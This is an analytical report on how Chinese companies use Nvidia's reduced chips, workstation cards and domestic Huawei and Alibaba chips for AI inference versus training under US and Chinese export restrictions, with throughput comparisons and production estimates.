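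*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this difference to police a treaty on AI. Inspectors would allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still generate text efficiently but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. The paper also warns that training methods designed for scattered chips are improving, which would weaken such checks.

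Inside a server, the H20's links are as fast as the H100's and more than twice as fast as the H800's 400 GB/s. But Ant Group's H20 servers had half as many network connections to other servers as the H800 servers in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. A cluster that needs 6.7 times as many chips also has far more traffic to coordinate.

More chips also mean more failures. Suppose each chip fails once in five years. A cluster of 1,000 chips would have a failure about every 44 hours, and a cluster of 6,700 about every six and a half hours. Each failure usually forces the whole training run to stop and go back to its last saved state. A group of 16 chips serving a model would have a failure about once in 16 weeks, and only the users connected to that group would notice.

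Training also demands more of a chip's software. The software has to run the backward pass, coordinate thousands of chips and keep small numerical errors from building up in the parameters. Serving needs only the forward pass, and engineers can tune the software for one model on one type of chip. A chip with immature software is therefore easier to use for serving and for reinforcement learning rollouts.

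### Small groups, and different chips for each stage

To serve more users, a company loads the same model onto more groups of chips, and the groups hardly need to communicate with each other. DeepSeek used groups of 32 H800s for prefill and 144 for decode, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Ant Group served DeepSeek-R1 with 8 H20s per prefill group and 16 per decode group, partly so that a failure would affect fewer requests.

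Many operators keep the two stages on separate chips, as Mooncake does. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), from the team behind the open-source serving software SGLang, explains that on shared chips, new prompts keep interrupting answers already under way. When the stages are separated, the prefill group sends the finished KV cache to a decode group. The groups can use different hardware, with strong arithmetic for prefill and fast memory for decode. *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (2025) did this with GPUs from two vendors and a small 7-billion-parameter model. Huawei's cloud can run prefill on its 910B and decode on its 910C, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025).

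*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot and Tsinghua University, estimates what a mixed fleet would gain. They measured the speed of a trillion-parameter model and used the results to model the whole system, with prompts averaging 27,000 tokens and answers of 1,024 tokens.

| Fleet | Requests per second |
|---|---|
| 96 H20s | 2.11 |
| 64 H20s and 32 H200s, with the H200s reading the long prompts | 3.24 |

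The mixed fleet of H20s and H200s handles 54% more requests than the all-H20 fleet, but H200s cost more, and at equal cost the gain is about 15%. In the best arrangement of the all-H20 fleet, nine of the twelve eight-chip units do prefill, the work H20s are least suited to.

Sending the KV cache takes time, especially between data centres. The Moonshot model has an unusually small cache and needed only 13% of a 100-gigabit link. A single eight-chip unit running MiniMax-M2.5, which has conventional attention, would produce about 60 gigabits of cache a second with 32,000-token prompts. *PDD* (2026) reports transfers between data centres of 1 to 20 seconds, long enough to account for most of the response time of the requests it examined. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) also found cases where the transfer took more time than a faster decode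 chip saved.

A company that splits the stages this way will want its strongest chips for prefill, but it also needs them for training. Serving can therefore still compete with training for those chips, even if H20s do all the decoding. Caching reduces this competition by removing most of an agent's prefill.

### Measured speeds

The best measurements are for DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 have the same architecture, so their results are roughly comparable. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) has the newest H20 results, but they are for a much larger model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Speeds in the table are per chip, with contexts of about 4,000 tokens (5,000 for the H800).

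| Chip and model | Source | Prefill, tokens/s | Requests in decode | Decode, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20, DeepSeek-R1 | Zhang and colleagues | about 2,060 | 48 | 714 |
| H100, DeepSeek-V3 | LMSYS | about 6,290 | 128 | about 2,170 |
| H800, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* | 4,026 | not given | 1,850 |
| H20 (96 GB version for prefill, 141 GB version for decode), DeepSeek-V4-Pro | LMSYS | about 450 | 32 | 703 |

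The H100 processed about three times as many tokens as the H20 in both prefill and decode, while individual users received answers at similar speeds, about 15 to 17 tokens a second. The simple argument instead predicts a nearly sevenfold gap in prefill and a much smaller one in decode. The comparison isn't clean, because different teams ran the tests four months apart and LMSYS simulated part of the H100's decode result.

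Even so, the prefill gap is probably smaller than expected because the H100s spent more of their time on work other than arithmetic. At 2 operations per active parameter, the H100s reached about 24% of their 8-bit peak and the H20s about 52%. LMSYS lost time to communication between servers and to an uneven load on the experts. In decode, DeepSeek's arithmetic-heavy attention and the large batches put the H20 at a disadvantage.

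In a busy service running a model like this, an H20 does about a third as much work as an H100. Because training resembles prefill, the H100's per-chip advantage in training may also be closer to threefold than sevenfold. If so, the difficulty of keeping a much larger cluster synchronized matters about as much as the speed of each chip.

The H20 does far better in small batches. Eight H20s generated up to 271 tokens a second for a single DeepSeek-V4-Pro user, compared with a reported 383.7 on Nvidia's much newer B300. The B300 was only 1.42 times as fast, although it has 1.67 times the memory bandwidth and about 46 times the peak arithmetic speed (with 4-bit numbers, against 8-bit on the H20). The two runs were not a controlled comparison, but the gap would have been many times larger if arithmetic speed had been the limit.

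That speed depended on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in a single pass. Wrong guesses waste computation, so the method works best when the chip has spare computing capacity. In Ant Group's tests with one request per H20, guessing further ahead raised the speed from 43 to 52 tokens a second. With 32 requests, it lowered the speed from 675 to 554 because the chip had become compute-bound. Going from 32 requests to 48 increased output by only 6%.

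### Long prompts, large batches and power

The H20's weak arithmetic shows most directly on long prompts. On 32 H20s, a user of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would wait 5.9 seconds for the first word of an answer to a 128,000-token prompt, and 43.7 seconds for a million-token prompt, according to LMSYS. Long contexts also slow decode. With a million tokens of context, each chip could hold only four requests, and its output fell to 177 tokens a second.

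At such lengths the choice of model can matter more than the choice of chip. *RoofLang* calculates that DeepSeek V4 Flash can decode 9.6 times as fast as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on the same 64 chips with 64,000 tokens of context, and 16.7 times as fast with a million, largely because it moves less data per token. Prefill is usually compute-bound and decode memory-bound, but *SPAD* (2025) found that decode shifts towards being compute-bound in large batches, and prefill towards being memory-bound with very short or very long prompts.

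A company short of capacity will put as many requests into each batch as it can without making users wait too long, because larger batches let it use fewer chips. But the H100 pulls ahead of the H20 when batches are large. The H20 gets its best results with small batches, which give users fast answers but make each token expensive.

The H20 also needs more power and space for the same output. In the DeepSeek tests, the H100 produced about 1.7 times as many tokens per watt of rated chip power as the H20. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 7,583 tokens a second per chip on Nvidia's newer GB200, more than ten times Ant Group's figure, though with prompts half as long. To match that, an operator would need about ten times as many H20s, plus the servers and network equipment to connect them. The extra space and power add to the cost of every token,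 even though China's data centres have both to spare.

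## Nvidia's reduced chips in Chinese inference fleets

Chinese companies bought the H20 in very large numbers until the United States and then China restricted it. They then hoped to buy the stronger H200, but few have arrived. In 2026 they turned to Nvidia's workstation cards, which are built for powerful desktop computers.

### How many H20s the companies bought

Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first quarter of 2025, according to a story in The Information relayed by Chen. Many of the orders were for an upgraded version with newer high-bandwidth memory. The research firm Omdia also gave a figure of $16 billion, but for the over one million H20s that Chinese companies stockpiled in 2024, according to TechIntelPro's summary of its findings, *Omdia* (2025).

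Nvidia's accounts support the 2025 date. Its revenue from China for all products was about $17.1 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025, so H20s are unlikely to have made up $16 billion of it. In the next quarter, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the licence requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. These three amounts total about $15.1 billion, close to The Information's figure. The $16 billion is therefore best understood as orders placed in early 2025, of which Nvidia probably delivered less than a third.

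The count of a million chips may still be about right for 2024. At $12,000 to $15,000 each, a million H20s would have cost $12 to $15 billion, which fits within Nvidia's revenue. The summary may combine a chip count for one year with an order value from the next. The $4.6 billion of deliveries in early 2025 would have added 300,000 to 400,000 chips, bringing the total to perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 million. This total is an estimate based on prices, because the companies have not published their holdings.

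Caijing reported that ByteDance had stockpiled 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) worth of chips, which the company denied. If these were all H20s, ByteDance alone would have accounted for 80% of a year of Nvidia's sales in China. The figure more likely includes other chips, or orders that Nvidia never filled.

### What they used them for

Caijing reported that Tencent spent about 2 billion yuan on chips from ByteDance, mostly H20s, to support its AI development and its chatbot Yuanbao. It also reported that ByteDance offered less than 10% of its computing power for sale and kept the rest for itself. Omdia likewise found that the companies used their Nvidia chips mainly for internal projects, but its example was of training rather than inference. It said Tencent had used such chips to train Hunyuan-Large, a model released in November 2024.

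The April 2025 licence requirement forced companies to prioritise how they used the chips they had. On Tencent's results call that May, Martin Lau said its stockpile would go first to uses that earned money immediately, such as advertising and content recommendation. Next came training language models, which needed the higher-end chips. He thought Tencent had enough of these for several more generations of models. He expected most of the additional demand to come from inference, which Tencent planned to meet with more efficient software, smaller models and other chips, either Chinese or still available to import. In August Lau repeated that Tencent had enough chips for training and many options for inference.

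Lau had reason to reassure investors, and he gave no numbers. Still, a company following this plan would buy weaker chips for inference so that it could keep its best ones for training. Its purchases would shift towards inference while its training capacity stayed the same. The reserve did not solve the problem permanently, and by November 2026 Lau was warning that the next Hunyuan model might take longer.

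### Beijing's limits on the H20 and H200

The US government said in July 2025 that it would allow H20 sales again. About two weeks later China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and in August Chinese officials urged companies to avoid it. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation card that Nvidia had cut down for China. Some companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the cards.

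*Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) gives a different explanation, citing Reuters' sources who said Chinese companies had little interest in the card because they hoped Washington would allow something better. Both explanations may be true, since a company waiting for the H200 would have found the regulator's instruction easy to follow.

H200 deliveries to China lagged far behind American approvals. Washington had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies by May 2026, but they had received no chips as of mid-June because Chinese officials discouraged the purchases, according to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's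 *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Kessler also pressed staff to approve licences faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Beijing then allowed in some H200s, with conditions. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply to buy limited numbers for training but should favour Chinese chips for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000, according to The Information, as cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which also gives the purchase conditions. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. James reported that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the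 power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, according to Reuters' unnamed sources. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, AsiaOne reported. At the price of H200 servers a year earlier, that would pay for roughly 65,000 chips, which is consistent with the internet companies' reported holdings but far below the 600,000 reported in storage. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the stored chips, or the sources may have overstated the number.

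Kress also said that Nvidia had no current plans for further shipments. The H20 belongs to the same generation, so the halt appears to cover it too.

Even 10,000 H200s make a useful training cluster. The H200 matches the H100's peak arithmetic speed, and at 40% of that peak, 10,000 of them could train a model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens in about eight days. They would add little capacity to a fleet serving hundreds of millions of users.

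### The turn to workstation cards

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have been buying the RTX Pro 6000D and the RTX Pro 5000 for simpler AI work, according to an October 2026 summary by China Money Network. They have ordered far more of the newer RTX Pro 5500, which Nvidia launched in September and which needs no American licence. The reported orders grew within weeks:

| Date of report | Orders from China |
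|---|---|
| 13 October 2026 | over 2 million |
| 20 October | over 6 million, of which over 3 million from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent |
| 4 November | about $70 billion, or some 6.4 million at $11,000 each |
| 2 December | over 10 million |

All of these figures come from press reports, mostly based on unnamed sources. Reuters reported the second figure, in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Bloomberg reported the third, as relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, and The Information reported the last, as relayed by 정 (2026) in *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*.

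The orders are a poor guide to how many cards the companies will have. Ten million cards at $11,000 each would cost $110 billion, more than the roughly $104 billion that China Money Network expected the three largest buyers to invest in 2026. Nvidia had told its partners they might receive 5% to 10% of what they asked for, so every buyer has a reason to ask for more than it needs. Nvidia plans to make six million cards over the next one to two years, according to 정, while one of Reuters' sources put the limit at three million in 2027. Bloomberg's sources expected only tens of thousands to reach China in the next few months. Commercial deliveries start in early 2027, so the RTX Pro 5500 hardly affects how Chinese companies use their computing power in 2026.

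| Chip | US position | Beijing's position | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Licence needed since April 2025 | Discouraged purchases from August 2025 | No new shipments; companies still use those they have |
| H200 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 | Allows limited imports for training | About 10,000 each at several companies; shipments stopped |
| RTX Pro 6000D | Sold without a licence | Told companies to stop buying it in September 2025 | Companies reportedly bought it in 2026 |
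| RTX Pro 5500 | Sold without a licence | Reviewing whether companies need it | Samples due in December, deliveries from early 2027 |

### What the workstation cards can do

Since April 2025 Nvidia has needed a licence to sell China a chip with memory as fast as the H20's. The workstation cards have faster arithmetic but slower memory than the H20.

| | H20 | RTX Pro 5000 (72 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | about 258 trillion |
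| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 1.34 TB/s |
| Crossover, operations per byte | 37 | about 190 |
| Memory | 96 GB, high-bandwidth | 72 GB, GDDR7 |
| Links to chips in the same server | 900 GB/s | about 128 GB/s |
| Maximum rated power | 400 W | 300 W |

Nvidia advertises 2,064 trillion operations per second for the RTX Pro 5000, assuming 4-bit numbers and that the chip skips half the multiplications. With 16-bit numbers and no skipping, the chip performs 258 trillion operations per second. That gives it a processing performance of 4,128, below the American threshold of 4,800.

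GDDR7 is the memory used in ordinary graphics cards, and it is cheaper and slower than high-bandwidth memory. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the RTX Pro 6000D, which uses GDDR7, moves 1,398 GB a second, just under the American limit of 1,400. The RTX Pro 5500 has 84 GB of GDDR7, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026). If the same limit applies to it, its bandwidth is also at most about a third of the H20's. These cards exchange data through PCIe, the standard slot connection inside a computer, which is about a seventh as fast as the H20's links.

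Slow memory makes the cards poor at decode. With the 30-billion-parameter dense model from the previous section, an RTX Pro 5000 could generate at most 22 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 67 on an H20. After loading the parameters, it would have room for the stored context of 11 requests, compared with 33 on an H20. The card does much better with small models. A model with 8 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers takes up only 8 GB, so the card could generate up to 168 tokens a second for a single user.

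Prefill suits the cards better, since on paper the RTX Pro 5000's arithmetic is 1.7 times as fast as the H20's. A company could use workstation cards to process prompts and H20s to generate answers, as long as the model fits in memory. Tencent's Hy4 flash needs 224 GB with 8-bit numbers, so four RTX Pro 5500s could hold it with 112 GB to spare. DeepSeek-V3 needs 671 GB, which would fill eight of them and leave no room for any user's context. The model would have to run on more than one server, with its experts exchanging data over slow connections.

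Training a model takes much more memory than running it. The software stores the parameters, their pending changes and running averages of past changes, which typically take about 16 bytes per parameter. A 30-billion-parameter model therefore needs 480 GB, so at least six RTX Pro 5500s would have to work on each copy and exchange data throughout every step. Combining the changes from different copies is also slow. Sending 60 GB in one direction takes about 0.9 seconds over PCIe, compared with 0.13 seconds over the H20's links. Engineers can overlap some of this transfer with calculation, but a smaller share of it when the links are slower.

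A 3-billion-parameter model needs only 48 GB and fits on a single card, so cards need to communicate only to combine their changes. This probably explains the results of recent tests by ByteDance and other companies. 정 wrote, citing The Information, that the companies found they could pre-train small models by connecting large numbers of RTX Pro 5500s. Liu's original story, *Nvidia’s Desktop Chips Become China’s Fallback for AI Training*, is based on three people with direct knowledge. The companies ran these tests before commercial deliveries began, and small models are far from frontier ones. Desktop chips also use more power and cost more to run than data-centre chips for the same work.

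### Whether the purchases show a shift to serving

All three of Reuters' sources said the buyers plan to use the RTX Pro 5500s mainly for inference, which is plausible given the chips' specifications. The companies probably want much more serving capacity, but these plans don't show that they have moved capacity away from training.

Chinese companies could only buy the chips that were for sale. Nvidia is not allowed to sell its B300 to China, and Beijing held back the H200. A company that wanted to double both its training and its serving would still have bought H20s in 2024 and ordered workstation cards in 2026, and looked for training capacity elsewhere, such as in rented data centres abroad. Its chip purchases in China would look like those of a company giving up on training. The rush to buy H20s in early 2025 is also ambiguous, because DeepSeek's R1 had just increased demand for serving,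 but companies also had good reason to expect a ban and stock up.

A chip's type also doesn't establish how its owner uses it. Tencent reportedly trained Hunyuan-Large on chips of this kind, and any of these chips can generate rollouts for reinforcement learning. Even the H200's official purpose is weak evidence, because Beijing approves H200s for training, so a company that wants them for serving has an incentive to say they are for training.

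Prices on the unofficial market suggest that demand for stronger chips persists. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $110,000 per chip, about ten times the price of an RTX Pro 5500. The H200 has about three and a half times the memory bandwidth of a workstation card and at least three times the arithmetic speed, so speed alone does not explain the difference. Some buyers may be paying for immediate delivery, or for the memory and fast links that large models need even in serving. But those links matter most in training, so a company that had lost interest in training would have less reason to pay so much for them.

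## Chinese-made chips: serving first, training later

Companies that can't get enough Nvidia chips can also buy Chinese-made ones, which so far have mostly done inference. *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026) says companies usually trained on foreign chips and served on domestic ones. Nvidia's H20 went to serving because it calculates slowly. Huawei's chips calculate several times faster than the H20, so immature software, trouble with large clusters and a shortage of fast memory did more than speed to keep them out of training. In November 2026 Alibaba said it was training its next Qwen model on chips of its own design, so the division has started to weaken.

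### The chips and their makers

Huawei is by far the largest Chinese supplier of AI chips. Its Ascend 910C went into mass production in early 2025 and combines two of the older 910B chips in one package, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). Its successor, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training.

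| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | about 1,500 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 296 trillion |
| Memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Crossover, operations per byte | 470 | 625 | 250 | 74 |
| Links to other chips | about 0.8 TB/s | 2 TB/s | 2 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
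| Planned or actual start | early 2025 | early 2026 | late 2026 | 2024 |

The 950 columns show the specifications Huawei announced, as listed in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. The 910C's arithmetic speed comes from the 2025 paper on serving models with Huawei's CloudMatrix384, and its link speed is calculated from Huawei's statement that the 950 raised it 2.5-fold. The table follows Epoch AI and TrendForce, which both describe two large dies (separate pieces of silicon) in each 910C. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says instead that Huawei cut the 910C back to the 910B's specifications, possibly because of manufacturing problems.

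The 950DT matches the H20's memory bandwidth and has more than three times its arithmetic speed and twice its link speed. On paper it is a much better training chip than the H20, though only about half as fast as an H100. The 950PR, unlike the H20, has high arithmetic speed relative to its memory bandwidth. Its crossover is even higher than the H100's, which suits prefill but not decode. With the 30-billion-parameter dense model used earlier, a 950PR could generate at most 27 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 67 on a 950DT or an H20.

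Huawei probably made two versions of the 950 because high-bandwidth memory is scarce. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of memory that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT could already make in quantity at the start of 2026. This let Huawei reserve its limited supply of high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT. The 950 has less peak computing power than the 910C it replaces, because Huawei shrank each of its two dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, which matters more now that Huawei depends on a Chinese factory. However, the 950 can calculate directly with 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers.

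The product Huawei sells falls somewhat short of what it announced. TrendForce reports that the Atlas 350, a card built around the 950PR, has 112 GB of memory and 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth, and draws 600 watts. Tom's Hardware gives its 4-bit speed as 1,560 trillion operations a second, compared with the 2,000 trillion Huawei had announced for the chip.

The other designers publish too little for a useful comparison:

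- **Alibaba** designs chips through its subsidiary T-Head. The Zhenwu M890 has been on sale since August 2026 in supernodes, large groups of chips with fast links between them. Alibaba says its successor, the V900, will have three times the M890's computing performance. It plans mass production in the first quarter of 2027, and a further chip, the J900, for 2028, according to a transcript of its November results call, 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026).
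- **Cambricon**, an independent designer, was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, including 300,000 of its best models, the Siyuan 590 and 690. Tom's Hardware took these figures from a Bloomberg report, which put its expected 2025 output at 142,000.
- **Baidu** designs the Kunlun series through its subsidiary Kunlunxin. The P800 has done both serving and some training.
- **Enflame** counts Tencent as its largest shareholder and main customer, and has sold it cards designed for inference. How much of Tencent's language-model traffic they handle is not public.
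- **ByteDance** was developing its own inference chip and discussing manufacture with Samsung, Reuters reported in February 2026 from unnamed sources. They said it planned to make at least 100,000 that year. ByteDance called the information inaccurate.

ByteDance also buys from smaller suppliers. Liu (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, reported in the South China Morning Post that ByteDance had bought tens of thousands of chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai company. An industry insider quoted in *华为43%，寒武11%*, a columnist's article in 钛媒体, said the company chose Iluvatar because Huawei couldn't deliver, Cambricon had only just resumed supply, and Iluvatar had chips in stock.

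### Why inference came first

Nearly all AI developers learned to program on CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips. Moving a model to another chip means replacing its CUDA kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation, and tuning the replacements to run fast. Serving a finished model requires only a fixed set of kernels, because the model's design no longer changes. Researchers developing a new model keep changing the design, and any change can require a kernel that nobody has written for that chip.

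Open models also helped by giving every chipmaker the same target. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and a couple of weeks later SiliconFlow, a company that serves models for others, had it running on Huawei's cloud. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) describes the race that followed to run Chinese models on Chinese chips. Once a chipmaker has tuned its software for R1, every customer who wants to serve R1 can use that work, but a company training a new model gets no such help.

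A buyer can also try out a new chip for inference at little risk. It might install a few servers, send them 1% of its requests, and switch back to Nvidia chips if the answers are slow or the servers crash. A buyer can't test training this way, because the most serious faults may appear only when thousands of chips work in step for weeks. Inference can also run on a mix of chips, since a slow group does not hold up a fast one.

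Huawei has since worked on both problems. In 2026 it introduced CANN Next, software that resembles CUDA more closely. Wccftech reported that this made the 950PR more attractive and that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it. Huawei also builds very large supernodes, such as the CloudMatrix384, which connects 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's comparable rack connects 72. In *Huawei’s Ascend 950 AI processor*, Peddie describes a planned system of 8,192 950DTs that would match about 4,100 H100s in peak arithmetic speed.

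Large models need supernodes because no ordinary server has enough memory to hold them during training. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max has 2.4 trillion parameters. At the typical 16 bytes per parameter, training it would take 38.4 TB of memory, so a single copy would need at least 267 Huawei 950DT chips, which would exchange data at every step. In a supernode, all of that data can travel over the fast links.

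### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Ascend chips

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1's success. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor on them but met persistent technical problems, and it could not complete a successful training run even with help from a team of Huawei engineers. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend chips for inference. The newspaper gave the training problems as the main reason the model missed its planned May launch, along with slow preparation of training data.

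DeepSeek then began to design its models with Chinese chips in mind. The August 2025 documentation for V3.1 mentions an 8-bit number format intended for the next generation of these chips. V3.2-Exp ran on both Ascend and Cambricon chips from its release day. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek had written some of the model's kernels in TileLang, a programming language that works on chips from several makers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that by 2026, demand for serving DeepSeek's V4 was helping to drive Huawei's chip sales.

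All of this concerns inference. China Money Network says DeepSeek and Z.ai are reportedly building data centres with large numbers of Huawei chips, but it doesn't say what the chips will be used for. The 2025 failure is also dated, since it involved the 910 generation and the software of that time, and DeepSeek has had more than a year to learn from it.

### What companies have trained on Chinese chips

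At about the time DeepSeek was struggling, Huawei completed a large training run on its own Ascend chips. It reported in 2025 that it had used 8,192 of them to train Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters. The chips could therefore pre-train a large model, at least when the company that made them and wrote their software ran the training, but outside developers have been slower to use them for this.

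| Model | Chips | What the training covered |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's Qianfan-VL (2025) | More than 5,000 Kunlun P800s | Continued pre-training |
| Ant Group's Ling (2025) | Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon chips | Training on a mixed cluster |
| Z.ai's GLM-Image (early 2026) | Chinese chips only | The model's entire training |
| Alibaba's next Qwen (November 2026) | T-Head chips | Not specified; under way |

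Continued pre-training starts from parameters set in an earlier run, so Baidu's cluster did only part of the training for Qianfan-VL. It was still a sizeable test, since more than 5,000 chips had to work together. Ant's case is harder to judge without knowing how much of the work each maker's chips did.

GLM-Image, Z.ai's image generator, is the clearest case of a complete training run on Chinese chips, but it is small. It has 16 billion parameters, probably 10 to 100 times fewer than Z.ai's largest models, according to Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*. They found a job advertisement in which Z.ai said it had trained the model entirely on domestic chips. At 16 bytes per parameter, GLM-Image needs 256 GB of memory during training, which would fit on three 910Cs. Z.ai could therefore keep each copy of the model within one server and avoid most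 of the traffic between servers that makes a frontier model hard to train. The advertisement doesn't give the number of chips or the length of the run.

Wu and colleagues guessed in June 2026 that Chinese developers often used domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. They expected exceptions for small models and for the later stages of training large ones. ByteDance's job advertisements suggest it was preparing to use domestic chips more. In one, it gave priority to applicants who had optimised inference, training or communication on Ascend or Cambricon chips. Another was for a specialist in serving models with CUDA, so ByteDance was still using Nvidia chips for some inference.

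Alibaba's announcement of 19 November goes further than any of these. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the Qwen team was already training its next-generation model on T-Head chips, and that Model Studio, Alibaba's platform for selling access to its models, was serving them on domestic chips. He did not disclose the size of the new model, the number or type of chips, or whether Nvidia chips were also being used.

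Wu also did not specify the stage of training, and this is the most important gap. A company could truthfully say that it was training on domestic chips if it pre-trained a model on Nvidia chips and used its own chips only for the rollouts in reinforcement learning. Using them for rollouts would be a much smaller step than using them for a full pre-training run, because rollouts are inference.

Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* reported that Wu also expected T-Head's chips to "fully support" ultra-large-scale training by the first quarter of 2027. This implies that they did not yet fully support it in November. The V900 is due to enter mass production that quarter, and Alibaba expects V900 supernodes to be available at commercial scale in the second quarter.

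He also had reasons to present T-Head favourably. 王 notes that Alibaba is preparing to list the subsidiary on the stock market. The new American chip restrictions also took effect on the day of the call, and analysts first asked about the restrictions' effect on cloud revenue.

Even so, Alibaba's plans for future chips are consistent with the announcement. It will reserve T-Head's best chips first for developing its own models and for close partners. For inference, it intends to buy more chips of various types, including from other Chinese makers. Tencent described the same policy for its Nvidia stockpile in 2025, keeping the best chips for training, but the chips Alibaba plans to reserve are Chinese. If Alibaba carries out this plan, it will no longer be safe to assume that a Chinese-made chip is used for inference. But 经济观察报's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026) reported in late November that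 Chinese chips in general still mostly handled inference and fine-tuning, which means adjusting a model that has already been trained.

### How many chips China makes

China Money Network put the 2026 supply of Chinese AI chips at 3.5 million, including about a million made abroad, and demand at more than five million. It gives no counting method, and its summary has at least one garbled date. The figures probably come from a Financial Times story published the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* covered that story, including its finding that Chinese production had doubled in a year but still fell short of demand.

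Other estimates for 2026 range from about two million to five million chips. The highest comes from an expert hosted by Deutsche Bank and is reported in ProPakistani's *China Overcomes US Sanctions With Local Chip Shipments to Hit 5 Million* and Digital Citizen's *China’s Domestic Chip Shipments Could Reach 5 Million Units in 2026*. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, counts only high-end chips for cloud data centres. SemiWiki repeats a target for Huawei alone from a 2025 Bloomberg report.

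| Estimate for 2026 | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| about 5 million | ProPakistani, Digital Citizen | "Domestic chips", from about 4 million in 2025 |
| 3.5 million | China Money Network | AI chips, a million of them made abroad |
| 2.6 million | 钛媒体 | AI chips from SMIC's main advanced production line |
| 2.12 million | DIGITIMES | High-end cloud chips from Chinese vendors, up 136% |
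| 1.5 million | Epoch AI | Huawei's Ascend chips |
| up to 1.6 million | SemiWiki | Huawei's Ascend dies |

The five million and 2.12 million figures can't cover the same products. DIGITIMES' growth rate implies about 900,000 chips in 2025, while the Deutsche Bank expert counted four million for that year. The higher figure presumably includes many weaker chips.

The two Huawei figures differ by almost a factor of two once both are counted in chips. A 910C or a 950 contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million. SemiWiki's page calls the 1.6 million "chips" in one place and "dies" in another. The Bloomberg figure also included dies that Huawei already had in stock and rested on its internal assumptions about defects, according to IEEE ComSoc. Epoch AI's estimate is newer and agrees with a Wall Street Journal report on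 Huawei's plans.

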